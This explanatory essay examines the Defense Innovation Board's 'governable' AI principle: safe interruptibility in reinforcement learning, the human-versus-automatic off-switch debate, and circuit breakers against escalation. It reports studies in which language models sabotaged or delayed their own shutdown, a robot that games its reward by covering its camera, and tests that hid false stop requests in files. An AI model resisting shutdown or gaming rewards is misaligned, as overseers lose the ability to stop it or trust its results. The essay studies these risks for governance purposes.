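For example, a video program might feed vehicle positions into a shared map that an artillery unit uses to plan strikes. Without isolation, a mislabeled farm truck appears as a target on everyone's map. Isolation lets operators disconnect the video program while the map keeps the positions that people have confirmed. The program fails gracefully if analysts can still watch the unlabeled video.

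These measures don't depend on knowing why a component failed, so they are useful against unexpected failures. They also conflict with DoD's plans to layer AI products on one another, since a component that is easy to disconnect can't be essential to everything else. The fallback also has to work in practice. Analysts who have spent two years approving labels may no longer be good at finding vehicles themselves.

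Engineers also have to consider what is safe for the whole system, because a shutdown meant to protect the reactor probably contributed to the loss of the submarine *Thresher*.

### Why a learning machine may avoid interruption

The hardest measure on the Board's list is safe interruptibility, which concerns machines that keep learning while people supervise them. The Board cited work on reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to choose the actions that bring more reward.

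*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, because the outdoor work matters more. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring walking time, outdoor work is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

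The operator only wanted to protect the robot from rain, but the robot's learning process treated the interruptions as part of the task. Orseau and Armstrong warned that in other circumstances a machine could learn to disable its off switch because doing so would lead to more reward.

Their first step was to change how the interruption works. The operator's button temporarily replaces the machine's own choice of action with an imposed one, such as stepping back from a cliff. In simplified form:

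imposed behavior with probability *θI*, and the machine's own behavior with probability 1 − *θI*

Here *I* indicates whether the conditions for an interruption hold, and *θ* is the probability that the machine then obeys. The machine is safely interruptible if *θ* rises to 1 over time and its own behavior still approaches what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

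Whether this works depends on how the machine learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the total future reward for each action in each situation. After every step, both move the old estimate part of the way toward a new one. The discount factor *γ* sets how much less future rewards count than immediate ones.

- **Q-learning:** reward + *γ* × the estimated value of the *best* action in the new situation
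- **Sarsa:** reward + *γ* × the estimated value of the action the machine *actually takes* in the new situation

The difference between Sarsa and Q-learning matters when an operator forces the next action. Sarsa includes the forced action in its estimate, so it assigns a lower value to places where interruptions are common. Q-learning uses the best available action, whether or not the operator allowed it.

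Orseau and Armstrong showed the effect with a small example. A machine can stay in place A and earn 0.9 per step, or go to place B and earn 1 per step. In B, an operator interrupts it at least half the time, and the action it is forced to take earns nothing. Each step's reward counts for half as much as the previous step's (*γ* = 0.5).

1. Without interruptions, going to B is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2.
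2. Staying in A is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.
3. With the interruptions, going to B is worth less than 1.75.

A machine that uses Sarsa learns to stay in A, where the operator never interrupts it. One that uses Q-learning assigns B a value of 2 and keeps going there. It collects less reward because that value doesn't account for the interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. They also proved that Safe Sarsa, a slightly modified version, is safely interruptible. When the operator interrupts, Safe Sarsa updates its estimate with an action drawn from the machine's own behavior instead of the forced action.

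The proofs depend on conditions that are hard to meet in war:

- There is a finite number of situations, and the machine can get from any one to any other. This rules out permanent losses, such as a destroyed truck.
- The machine keeps trying every action in every situation forever, including the dangerous ones.
- Rewards stay within fixed limits, and the machine adjusts its estimates by smaller and smaller amounts at a suitable rate.
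- The operator has specified the right reward, so the method doesn't correct a machine with the wrong goal.
- The interruption works through the machine's own actions. If a person picks up the robot, as in the warehouse, even Q-learning will learn that rain is bad for rewards.

The button also can't work every time at first, because constant interruption could prevent the machine from exploring. Under one schedule in the proof, with its constant set to the maximum, the machine would still ignore one valid interruption in 100 after 10,000 visits to the same situation. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable but slows learning. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the probability that the machine obeys could rise faster.

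They also proved a weaker result for an idealized agent that can handle a much wider range of environments but that no real computer could run. They did not know whether all algorithms could easily be made safe, including policy search, which adjusts a machine's behavior directly instead of through estimates of value. Developers commonly use methods of this type to train language models.

### Several learners at once

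A group of learning machines can prevent interruption even if each one is safely interruptible on its own. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, described two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's in front of Bob's. Both cars receive rewards for speed and a small penalty for driving too close. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is right behind him.

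Bob's car learns to tailgate because the penalty is smaller than the reward for keeping Adam from braking. Adam's brakes still work, but if he sees snow ahead, he is afraid to use them.

The remedy depends on what each machine can observe. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that, under similar assumptions, algorithms like Q-learning remain safe to interrupt if every machine sees what all the others did. They don't remain safe if each machine sees only its own actions. Suppose two machines earn a reward only when they choose the same number, 0 or 1, and an operator keeps forcing the first to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. The first machine will learn that 0 rarely earns a reward, but it can't tell that the interruptions are the reason.

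El Mhamdi and colleagues fixed this by signaling every machine whenever an operator interrupts any of them, so that they all discard the data from that step. Discarding data can also mislead a learner. If operators interrupted trucks only after the trucks drove into a ditch, deleting those steps would train the fleet as if ditches didn't exist. The proof avoids this problem because it assumes that interruptions don't depend on the outcome of the action.

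The Defense Innovation Board overstated how widely this research applies. It wrote that the work extended to "multi-agent and dynamic environments" and was therefore of particular interest for DoD's use of AI in the open world. But "dynamic" in the paper's title refers to how the machines learn, which interruptions should not change. El Mhamdi and colleagues assume that the machines can see the whole situation, that the number of situations is finite, and that no mistake is permanent. They also left neural networks, which most modern AI uses, for later work. Using the method for drones in a war would be harder still, because an enemy can jam the shared signal.

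### Do current models stop when told to?

Most language models don't learn from each interruption while they work, so the problem in the warehouse example doesn't arise in the same way. But training that rewards finished tasks might still make a model more likely to finish them. Several studies have looked at whether AI agents based on these models stop on request.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models worked through a list of simple problems and learned partway that continuing would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials to finish the list, even when explicitly instructed not to interfere. Results varied widely between models and depended heavily on the wording and placement of the instruction.

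Unclear instructions may explain much of this. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the behavior in their experiments. They took this as evidence against the idea that the models valued their own survival, but cautioned that the behavior could return in a modified test.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, used this finding to argue that the evidence is too weak to show that people would struggle to shut down an AI that threatened human existence. He added that Schlatter and colleagues had studied one task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the resistance that survived stronger instructions came from one model. His argument is reasonable for threats to human existence, but the governable principle sets a lower bar for concern. A commander needs to know if a stop command fails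 one time in 100, even if the failure would be far from catastrophic.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, partly answered the objection about a single task. They inserted stop requests, in six different wordings, into records of 150 software tasks and working sessions, and tested seven recent models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorized operator. Across all models, the rates of failure to comply were 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% in the three sets of tasks. The highest rate for one model on one set was 11.7%, while several models almost always complied.

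Some models checked the signature, confirmed that the request was genuine, and still put off stopping, sometimes explaining that the work was nearly finished. Others issued the next command without refusing, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

The signature made a large difference overall. Biyani and colleagues also ran two sets of tasks without it, and failures rose for most models. One model kept working after 47.5% of stop requests in one set. They then hid false stop requests in the files the models were reading. One model stopped for 26 of 32 false requests and another for none. In general, the models that obeyed genuine requests most often were also the easiest to stop with false ones.

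This trade-off would be serious for a military system, because an enemy would also want to use its off switch. Signed commands are a sensible defense, but they work only if both ends have the right codes, and the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado did not have them.

Biyani and colleagues tested only software work. They noted that their method would miss a model that prevented its operator from sending a stop request, and that a reply agreeing to stop doesn't prove that the program has ended.

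Engineers can avoid some of these problems by letting an operator end the program from outside, without relying on the model's cooperation, through controls that the model has no permission to change. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, whether anyone can halt a system depends on what the model produces, what the surrounding program has permission to do, and who controls those permissions. The models that sabotaged their shutdown could do so only because they had access to the shutdown mechanism.

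An outside switch may cut the system off in the middle of a task. Ending a program that is halfway through updating a database can corrupt the data, and cutting power to a moving truck can cause the crash the operator wanted to prevent. A cautious design would send a signed request to stop safely, wait a few seconds, and then use the outside switch if the system was still running.

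## Should a person or the machine switch the system off?

On the day of its vote, the Defense Innovation Board amended its governable principle to allow "human or automated" shutdown of AI systems, rather than guarantee that a person could always shut them down, as one member wanted. This flexibility makes sense for fast weapons, which may give an operator only seconds to act, but the Board extended it to every AI system, including slow ones where requiring a human switch would be little burden. DoD's 2020 version of the principle omits the words "human or automated."

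### The debate on 31 October 2019

The draft before the Defense Innovation Board required AI systems to be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behaved in unintended ways, as quoted in Nextgov's report on the meeting, *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI*. It was unclear who or what would do this. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) took the draft to mean that military AI should diagnose its own faults and shut off whatever was causing them, which it considered beyond existing technology. Milo Medin, a Board member and a vice president at Google, told reporters that the draft also allowed a person to shut a system off.

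Danny Hillis, a computer theorist, asked for the text to state clearly that a person can reliably deactivate any DoD AI system when necessary. He told the meeting that AI systems can develop behavior their designers struggle to predict, some of it "kind of self preserving", according to VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon*. CSET's *Ethical AI standards for DoD unveiled at Georgetown* quotes him as saying that when he had tried to govern such systems, they had found "very tricky ways around the rules".

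Eric Schmidt, the chairman, proposed adding that the system could be switched off either by a person or automatically, according to Defense Daily (2019). The members agreed and approved the report by voice vote. Michael McQuade of Carnegie Mellon University, who had led the discussion, told reporters afterwards that whether a machine or a person does this is "probably not as relevant" as being able to detect and stop unintended behavior.

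The Defense Innovation Board's minutes name seven participants, including Richard Murray, Daniela Rus and Jen Pahlka, but summarize the debate in two sentences and give no one's reasons. According to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*, Hillis wanted a switch that could work automatically or by hand. But Defense Daily quotes him asking for deactivation "by a human", and Medin also recalled that Hillis felt strongly about including the word "human", so he probably wanted a person to operate the switch. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, wrote that "some" members thought the draft left too much to chance, but Hillis is the only objector the reports identify.

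The amended clause includes the word "human", as Hillis wanted, but does not guarantee that a person can switch the system off. Because the clause contains "or", a system with an automatic cut-out and no human switch would satisfy it.

### Three versions of the clause

Schmidt told the meeting he did not know how DoD would respond, according to FedScoop's *Defense Innovation Board debuts AI ethics principles for defense*. The Department of Defense (2020) published its own wording the following February.

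| | Draft, October 2019 | Board's final text, 31 October 2019 | DoD's text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| How to stop a system | "disengage or deactivate" | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "disengage or deactivate" |
| Who or what stops it | Not stated | A person or an automatic mechanism | Not stated |
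| What justifies stopping it | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

DoD therefore returned to the draft's verbs and undid the one change the members had made in public. Its sentence also leaves unclear who can stop a system, since "possessing the ability" could describe either the AI or the department that builds it. According to PBS, Lieutenant General Shanahan of the JAIC said the principles were intentionally broad to avoid tying soldiers to restrictions that might become outdated. That may explain why DoD undid the change, but he was talking about the principles in general.

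Removing "escalatory" makes little difference to the literal meaning, because unintended escalation is a kind of unintended behavior. But the word gave engineers a specific reason to look for the danger of a "flash war." None of the three versions covers escalation that designers intended. If engineers build a system to answer every attack with a stronger one, that response is intended behavior, even if the exchange ends badly.

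The Washington Times (2020) reported that under DoD's new policy a human monitor could override the technology "at all times". Hillis had wanted something close to that, but DoD's text does not include that guarantee.

### Footnote 85

In footnote 85 of its supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board explained why it was reluctant to require a universal off switch. It thought it was worth discussing whether DoD should build AI systems that people can disable completely. But it noted that DoD already used weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that "setting a higher bar" for AI could constrain the department. The Board also called worries about AI systems learning to disobey commands "not unreasonable", and said this was why it had framed the principle as it did.

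The comparison with existing weapons is fair for some uses of AI. Nobody can recall an artillery shell once it has been fired. If engineers add software that helps the shell steer toward a tank in its last few seconds of flight, a rule that someone must be able to stop it would require a radio link. The link would add cost, the enemy could jam it, and an operator would have almost no time to use it.

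The comparison with a shell weakens the longer a system operates and the more choices it makes, so it is much weaker for a drone that searches for targets over several hours. People accept that they can't recall a shell because they know roughly where it will land and it lands within a minute or so. A drone that chooses among many possible targets is less predictable, and conditions can change while it flies, for instance if refugees start using the road below.

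The Board's clause does not make that distinction, though the Board could have required, for example, a human switch for any system that operates for more than a few minutes. A timer that disables the drone after six hours would count as automated deactivation, even if the drone began misbehaving in the first hour.

The worry that a system might disobey a shutdown command was more speculative in 2019 than it is now. Some language models have since delayed or sabotaged their own shutdown in experiments, although unclear instructions may explain much of that behavior.

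### The case for a person

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), which argues for meaningful human control of DoD's AI, defines the usual terms. A person "in the loop" is directly involved in a process, a person "on the loop" oversees an otherwise automated process, and a process with the person "off the loop" has no human involvement. An off switch gives a role to someone on the loop, who can leave the machine alone until something goes wrong.

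The best argument for giving a person the switch is that whether behavior is "unintended" depends on what people intended. A commander who sends a drone to watch a bridge knows whether she would want it to follow a truck that has just crossed. An automatic monitor can only compare the drone's behavior with limits written in advance.

Hillis's experience supports this argument. Medin told reporters that the switch could be a separate, simpler system that supervises the AI. It might be ordinary software with fixed rules, or hardware that makes certain actions physically impossible. Breaking Defense compared this to the gear that stopped old fighter planes from firing through their own propellers. Such devices are easier to check than the AI and can't be persuaded by it. But they prevent only the actions that someone thought to prohibit, and Hillis's point was that AI systems find gaps in the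 rules. If a rule stops a drone from firing within 500 meters of a hospital, the drone may still knock down the hospital's power line two kilometers away. A person watching might notice, if there is time. Medin expected such limits to be harder to set in cyber operations, where systems are interlinked and the consequences are less easy to understand.

False alarms are another reason to involve a person, because an operator can check an alarm before abandoning a mission.

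The argument from responsibility is less decisive than it first appears. The Board insisted that people remain responsible for AI systems, and Schmidt said there was a line that should not be crossed because doing so would violate "human control, human responsibility". But the Board's supporting document compared a commander's responsibility to consent, which must be voluntary, intentional and informed. A commander can meet those conditions when she decides to use a system, even if she can't stop it later. Armies already use this basis to hold people responsible for the shells they fire.

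Being "informed" is difficult for a commander because, as the Board also wrote, machine-learned components may make it harder to estimate when a system is failing or acting outside its domain. The less a commander can predict at launch, the more her responsibility depends on being able to step in afterwards.

Neither the Board nor DoD specified how much human involvement is enough. The Board kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09 and quoted a 2016 statement in which American diplomats defended it. They argued that no single standard could fit every weapon, because the right level depends on factors such as the weapon's function, its controls and how close civilians are. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, told PBS in 2020 that "appropriate" is open to many interpretations. The diplomats reasonably argued against a universal standard,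 but their argument doesn't explain why DoD couldn't set a minimum for each type of weapon.

### The case for an automatic switch

Brookings thought the main question in the October debate was whether AI systems would have to be slow enough for people to intervene, which would often defeat their purpose. The problem is clearest in air defense. If a radar detects a missile 25 kilometers from a base, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 25 seconds at 1,000 meters per second.

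The operator can't use all of that time. In the following example, the base has to hit the missile at least 3 kilometers away, its interceptor averages 1,000 meters per second, and the computer needs 8 seconds to track and classify an object. These figures do not describe a particular system.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to impact | 83 s | 25 s |
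| Time until the missile is 3 km away | 73 s | 22 s |
| Latest launch, allowing 3 s for the interceptor's flight | 70 s | 19 s |
| Time left for a person, after 8 s of tracking | 62 s | 11 s |

Suppose an operator needs 5 seconds to notice an alert, 10 to read the display, 20 to ask another unit whether the object is a friendly aircraft, and 5 to give an order. That makes 40 seconds, which is 22 less than the time available against the slower missile but 29 more than the time available against the faster one. Doubling the radar's range to 50 kilometers would give the operator 36 seconds against the faster missile, still 4 too few.

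The table also assumes that the computer waits until the last possible moment to fire. If it instead fires as soon as it has classified the object, it may have time for a second shot if the first misses, but the operator has no time to stop the launch, even when the missile is slow.

When the operator may not have time to respond, someone still has to choose what the system does without a response. It can fire, which may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, or hold fire, which may leave the base undefended. A commander can make that choice in advance and change it with the situation. In Iraq in 2003, when friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, holding fire would often have been the better default. The commander still controls the system, but decides hours before the event and knows less about what will happen.

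Besides speed, the Board mentioned cost and the number of interactions as reasons to automate the switch. If one operator supervises 50 vehicles and each needs two minutes of help once an hour, the operator has 100 minutes of work every hour.

The Arms Control Association, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons, urged the Board to ensure human control over all weapon systems. Klare reported that the group also asked for autonomous systems to deactivate automatically if they lose contact with their operators. These requests are consistent, because an operator who has lost contact with a system can't switch it off.

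People are also poor supervisors of machines that are usually right, because they tend to accept the machine's answers too readily. This is called automation bias, and *Human Machine War*, edited by Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, opens with a chapter by Lauren Kahn on combating it on the battlefield. The Patriot crews of 2003 had this problem. But people can also be wrong when the machine is right. Brookings cited the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending toward them. Letting a person switch the system off helps only if the person's judgment is better than the machine's at that moment.

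Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy quoted by Brookings, thought that the speed of communications and processing weighs against relying on human decisions. He is probably right about missile defense and some cyber operations. But a person can take a day to decide whether to switch off software that predicts when a helicopter needs new parts. The governability principle covers both kinds of system, so speed can't justify leaving a human off switch out of the general rule. A better clause would have required a human switch wherever a person has time to use it, and an automatic one elsewhere.

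### When the enemy wants the system off

An automatic shutdown is a weakness that an enemy can exploit. The Board did not discuss an enemy who deliberately triggers the safety mechanism.

Suppose an air defense computer's automatic monitor shuts it down by mistake once a month, and restarting takes ten minutes. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so if the shutdowns are random, the chance that the computer is off when a particular raid arrives is about one in 4,300. If the enemy learns which radar signal causes the shutdown, it can send that signal just before every raid. The monitor's error rate in peacetime tests would not reflect this risk.

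The Arms Control Association's proposal has the same weakness. If drones deactivate whenever they lose contact, an enemy with a jammer can disable all of them at once. Continuing to attack without supervision would often be worse, so the best response is usually something less drastic than shutting down. A drone that loses contact could stop firing, keep sending or storing pictures, and fly home. The Board's clause allows this kind of disengagement as well as deactivation.

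An enemy can also deceive a human crew, for example with false reports that its equipment is faulty or with a forged stop command. But the enemy has to deceive each crew separately, whereas one signal may stop every machine that runs the same monitor.

An unnecessary shutdown can kill people even if no enemy caused it, for example by turning off the equipment that jams roadside bombs while a convoy is moving. Because "harm" in this principle includes harm to DoD's own operations, a needless shutdown would also be a harm the system is supposed to avoid. The clause contains no guidance on which harm matters more.

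One way to reduce the conflict is to let the machine pause and a person decide what happens next. An automatic monitor could take milliseconds to stop a drone from firing, and an operator could then take a minute to decide whether to resume or end the mission. This works well for attacks that can wait but poorly for air defense, where a missile may arrive during a one-minute pause.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

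Klare saw the governable principle as especially important for preventing escalation in a crisis, above all a nuclear one. The Board, however, put its practical suggestions on escalation under the responsible principle, where it wrote that decision makers need "off-ramps", usually political or diplomatic steps that ease a confrontation. Off-ramps take time to devise and communicate, and AI systems that interact with an enemy's systems may not leave enough time.

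The Board's model was the stock market, where regulators halt trading when prices cross set thresholds. In the United States, trading normally stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% and again when it falls 13%, and the market closes for the day if the index falls 20%. The pause gives people time to find out whether prices are falling for a good reason or because automated traders are reacting to one another.

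War has no exchange that can stop both sides. If American systems pause, the enemy's may continue, and the enemy may not know whether the pause is a peace signal, a fault or preparation for an attack. The Board warned that signals of this sort may become easier to misread as AI spreads. It proposed three measures that DoD could apply to its own systems:

- **Limits on force.** DoD could restrict the types or amounts of force that a system may use.
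- **Decoupling.** DoD could separate AI systems for cyber operations from one another, so that one system's reaction doesn't set off the rest.
- **Layered authorization.** More serious actions would need approval from more senior people. A patrol boat's software might jam a radar on its own, but need the captain's permission to fire a warning shot and an admiral's to attack the radar.

Limits on force can work even if only one side adopts them. Suppose two systems answer each other's attacks, each time with 20% more force than the last. If the first attack has a strength of 1 and each reply takes a second, the strength reaches about 6 after 10 seconds and about 38 after 20. If the American system can never use a strength above 2, the enemy's replies never exceed 2.4 and the exchange stops growing. The limit fails if the enemy is carrying out a planned attack instead of reacting, since the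 American system would then be too weak to respond.

Layered authorization has a similar drawback. People are slow, so requiring their approval delays a justified defense as well as an escalation. It is most useful for actions that DoD can safely delay, such as a "hack-back", a retaliatory cyber attack. The Board singled out the risk of hack-backs as DoD relies more on machine learning in cybersecurity. An attack may appear to come from one country when another launched it, so taking an hour to check could prevent retaliation against the wrong country.

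The Board asked DoD to "consider" what measures to put in place for systems with a foreseeable risk of unintentional escalation. This is milder than Brookings's account, which said the Board "strongly recommended" such measures. None of the Board's twelve formal recommendations requires circuit breakers, though the fifth calls for research on escalation.

An automatic off switch stops a weapon when nobody is available to control it. In August 2019 two scholars associated with the Air Force argued for the reverse in nuclear command, an AI-based system similar to Russia's Perimeter, or "dead hand", which is meant to make retaliation possible even after an attack has killed the country's leaders. The Board reported that the idea had met with serious skepticism. Shanahan and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, both said publicly that month that they personally thought DoD should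 not deploy such a system.

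## Did military testing culture produce this view of AI safety?

Military testing culture probably explains the Defense Innovation Board's proposals for dealing with AI accidents better than it explains the Board's focus on them. AI researchers and defense strategists, both of whom the Board cited, had already described the danger as unintended harm. The Board had another reason to focus on accidents, because the law of war already covered much of the harm soldiers do on purpose.

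"Testing culture" here means the habit of writing down what a weapon should do, testing whether it does so, and fixing the faults. People with that habit will tend to see a dangerous machine as a faulty one. There is good evidence that this military background made it seem natural for the Board to think of AI safety in terms of accidents, and that it supplied the remedies. There is not good evidence for the stronger claim that the Board would have defined AI safety differently without that background.

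### Signs of the testers' influence

The Defense Innovation Board began its discussion of reliability with DoD's long history of testing, and wrote that AI systems "ought not be any different". It listed unintended consequences among the questions systems engineers had faced before AI. It also treated testing as part of DoD's ethics, citing the department's commitment to testing as evidence that it had never regarded ethics as a late constraint on innovation, while conceding that people might not label this "ethics".

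The Board gave 14 of the supporting document's 74 pages to an appendix on acquisition and testing, compared with six pages on the law of war and two on other organizations' AI principles. MITRE supplied about nine of the 14 pages, but at the Board's request.

The timing also suggests a military source. DoD's Directive 3000.09 focused on failures and unintended engagements in 2012, four years before the best-known machine learning paper on AI accidents. DoD therefore didn't need AI researchers to point out that autonomous machines could cause accidents.

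The evidence about the people involved is weaker. Defense One (2026) described the Board as a civilian body whose members had included Schmidt, the businessman Michael Bloomberg and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. The Board's list of organizations in its DoD working group includes the military lawyers of every service, but not the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. That office may still have taken part, because the list ends with "other Components". The clearest link to the testers is David Sparrow of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for DoD. He attended a roundtable and gave an interview, and the Board thanked him in a footnote on test methods.

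Some of the engineering comparisons were not military either. The Board used the Navy's reactors as one model, but it also noted in its primary document that people built bridges and buildings before civil engineering was a formal discipline, and that many accidents followed. It cited Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, for that comparison.

### What the Board took from AI researchers

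The machine learning paper is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, then at Google, and colleagues. They defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of AI systems. Their running example was a cleaning robot, and they described five problems:

- The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter.
- It might earn its reward by cheating, for example by covering its camera so that it sees no mess.
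- People might be unable to check its work often enough.
- It might try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- It might meet conditions unlike those of its training, which is distributional shift.

The Board cited the paper only for distributional shift, and defined the term too narrowly. Its footnote describes a system that is still learning and learns bad behavior in a new environment. But a classifier that has stopped learning can also fail the first time it processes images of snow. Reward hacking, which is much harder for testers to catch, appears in the Board's discussion only as a brief warning about wrongly specified goals.

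In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and their colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divided AI safety into three parts. Specification concerns whether the system's goal matches what people want, robustness whether it keeps working when conditions change or someone interferes, and assurance whether people can monitor and control it. The reliable and governable principles cover much of robustness and assurance but almost nothing of specification. Testing culture may have contributed to this selection, since officials who already tested weapons under stress and built in ways to stop them would have recognized robustness and assurance.

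In listing causes of failure, such as hostile manipulation and unmodeled influences, the Board also cited a 2016 talk by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. It took its scheme for describing a system's safety-relevant characteristics from a team that included members of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

AI researchers also spoke to the Board directly. Amodei and Jack Clark, both of OpenAI by then, attended roundtables. Miles Brundage of OpenAI and Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, gave interviews. The Board named 70 outside experts, including these four. Its lists leave out DoD's own staff, so they can't show whether the Board heard more from researchers than from military testers, and they don't record what anyone said.

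Klare, who also took part, gave the most direct account of the reliability principle's origin. He described it and the traceability principle as responses to scientific critics who feared that AI might behave erratically or in ways people could not understand. This is one participant's interpretation, but it suggests that the principle came from researchers' concerns rather than testers'.

### Matching the words

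The Board also knew the AI principles that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adopted with American support in May 2019, and wrote that it had chosen the word "traceable" to match them. It did not say this about "reliable", but one OECD principle calls for AI systems to be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", and five months later the Board asked for "safety, security, and robustness" across the "entire life cycle".

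The table compares the Board's wording with earlier military and civilian texts. One of them is DoD's official Law of War Manual, which the Board quoted at length.

| The Board's wording | Military precedent | Civilian precedent |
|---|---|---|
| "domain of use" | Operational tests under realistic conditions | The "operational design domain" that engineers define for self-driving cars |
| "safety, security, and robustness" | "Resilient, robust, reliable, and secure AI" in the 2018 strategy | "Robust, secure and safe" in the OECD principles |
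| "entire life cycle" | The Defense Science Board's 2016 call for testing over the "entire system lifecycle" | "Entire lifecycle" in the OECD principles |
| "unintended harm" | "Unintended engagements" in Directive 3000.09 | "Unintended and harmful behavior" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| "disengagement or deactivation" | The Law of War Manual's suggestion that some weapons deactivate after a set time | Orseau and Armstrong's work on machines that people can safely interrupt |

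Each phrase has a plausible source in both weapons testing and AI research, so similar wording isn't enough to answer the question. Weapons testers and AI researchers also both drew on decades of accident research by engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry.

The changes DoD made to the Board's principles in February 2020 are better evidence. DoD replaced "robustness", the word used by the OECD and the AI researchers, with the testers' "effectiveness", and removed the strategists' "escalatory". These edits suggest that testers' language had more influence inside DoD than on the Board. But DoD also loosened "domain of use", which fits this explanation less well because testers need a precise domain.

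### Danzig's argument about losing control

Strategists had their own version of the accident framing. In May 2018, two months before Mattis asked for AI principles, Richard Danzig set it out in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He wrote about AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems together, and argued from experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems. His argument runs as follows:

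1. The American military pursues technological superiority partly to deter attacks.
2. Deterrence discourages people who mean harm, but it can't discourage an accident.
3. Other countries soon copy new technology, and many of them will spend less on safety.
4. As more countries field complex systems, those systems interact in more ways.
5. Superiority will therefore probably increase the risk of losing control, and nobody can reliably estimate by how much.

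The fourth step matters because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems. Ten systems can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, and testing each system on its own doesn't test any of those pairs.

The Board cited Danzig's report when it warned of a "flash war", and he attended one of its roundtables. He agreed with the testers that the main danger was unintended harm, but he was much less confident that anyone could measure it. He wanted the military to design systems that fail less destructively, to plan for accidents, and to work with opponents on reporting systems, shared controls and treaties. The governable principle reflects the first of these ideas. Agreements with opponents appear only in the Board's fifth recommendation, as a subject for research.

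CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) warned that people could lose effective control of events in war as militaries build machines that react faster than people can. A machine can contribute to that outcome even when it works exactly as its designers intended. There was also some overlap between the strategists and the people who wrote DoD's rules. Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the 2012 directive, hosted the launch of Danzig's report, according to CNAS, with officials from two government research agencies on the panel.

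### The law of war, Google and a board without power

Under the Law of War Manual, the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons", not on weapons. A commander who deliberately aims a working weapon at civilians breaks existing law, whatever software the weapon uses, but one whose weapon hits civilians because of an unforeseeable fault may have broken no law. If the principles were to add only what existing rules missed, as the Board's members said, they would naturally focus on unforeseen faults.

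The Board applied this reasoning to the equitable principle. It expected the principle to matter more outside combat because DoD "already intends to inflict harm on adversaries, when legal and ethical". It also called AI systems "tools" without legal or moral agency, and warned against thinking of them as human. People who see AI as a tool will worry more that it might break or that someone might misuse it than about what it has learned to pursue. The law of war best explains what the Board left out, and that explanation doesn't depend on testing culture.

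The dispute over Project Maven explains why the principles exist better than it explains what they contain. Klare wrote in December 2019 that DoD's leaders started the study because they feared more resistance like Google's. He also saw it as a response to the campaign for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. According to PBS, Shanahan told the Associated Press in 2020 that the principles were helping DoD regain support from the technology industry. His statement is an official's view of the principles' effect and doesn't establish DoD's motive.

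DoD could still have favored the accident framing because it wanted to reassure engineers. Supporters and opponents of military AI disagree about which weapons to build, but they can agree on preventing malfunctions, since few people want weapons that malfunction. Google had promised not to develop AI for weapons, and DoD could hardly make the same promise.

The Board's lack of authority is a weaker explanation. It could only advise, and in its primary document it wrote that it had not designed the principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities". But a few months earlier it had asked Congress to change the law on testing software, and it could have proposed limits on AI weapons in the same way. In a footnote, the Board acknowledged public comments calling for a ban on autonomous weapons and referred readers to its appendix on the law of war, which describes existing law without discussing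 a ban.

### Where the accident framing works

Under the accident framing, engineers can list failures, test for them, isolate a faulty component and provide a way to stop the system. The framing also covers a broad range of harm, from a wrongly grounded helicopter to two patrol drones that misread each other. Brookings thought this framing could unite DoD and its critics, since both wanted to prevent out-of-control systems that violate the laws of war.

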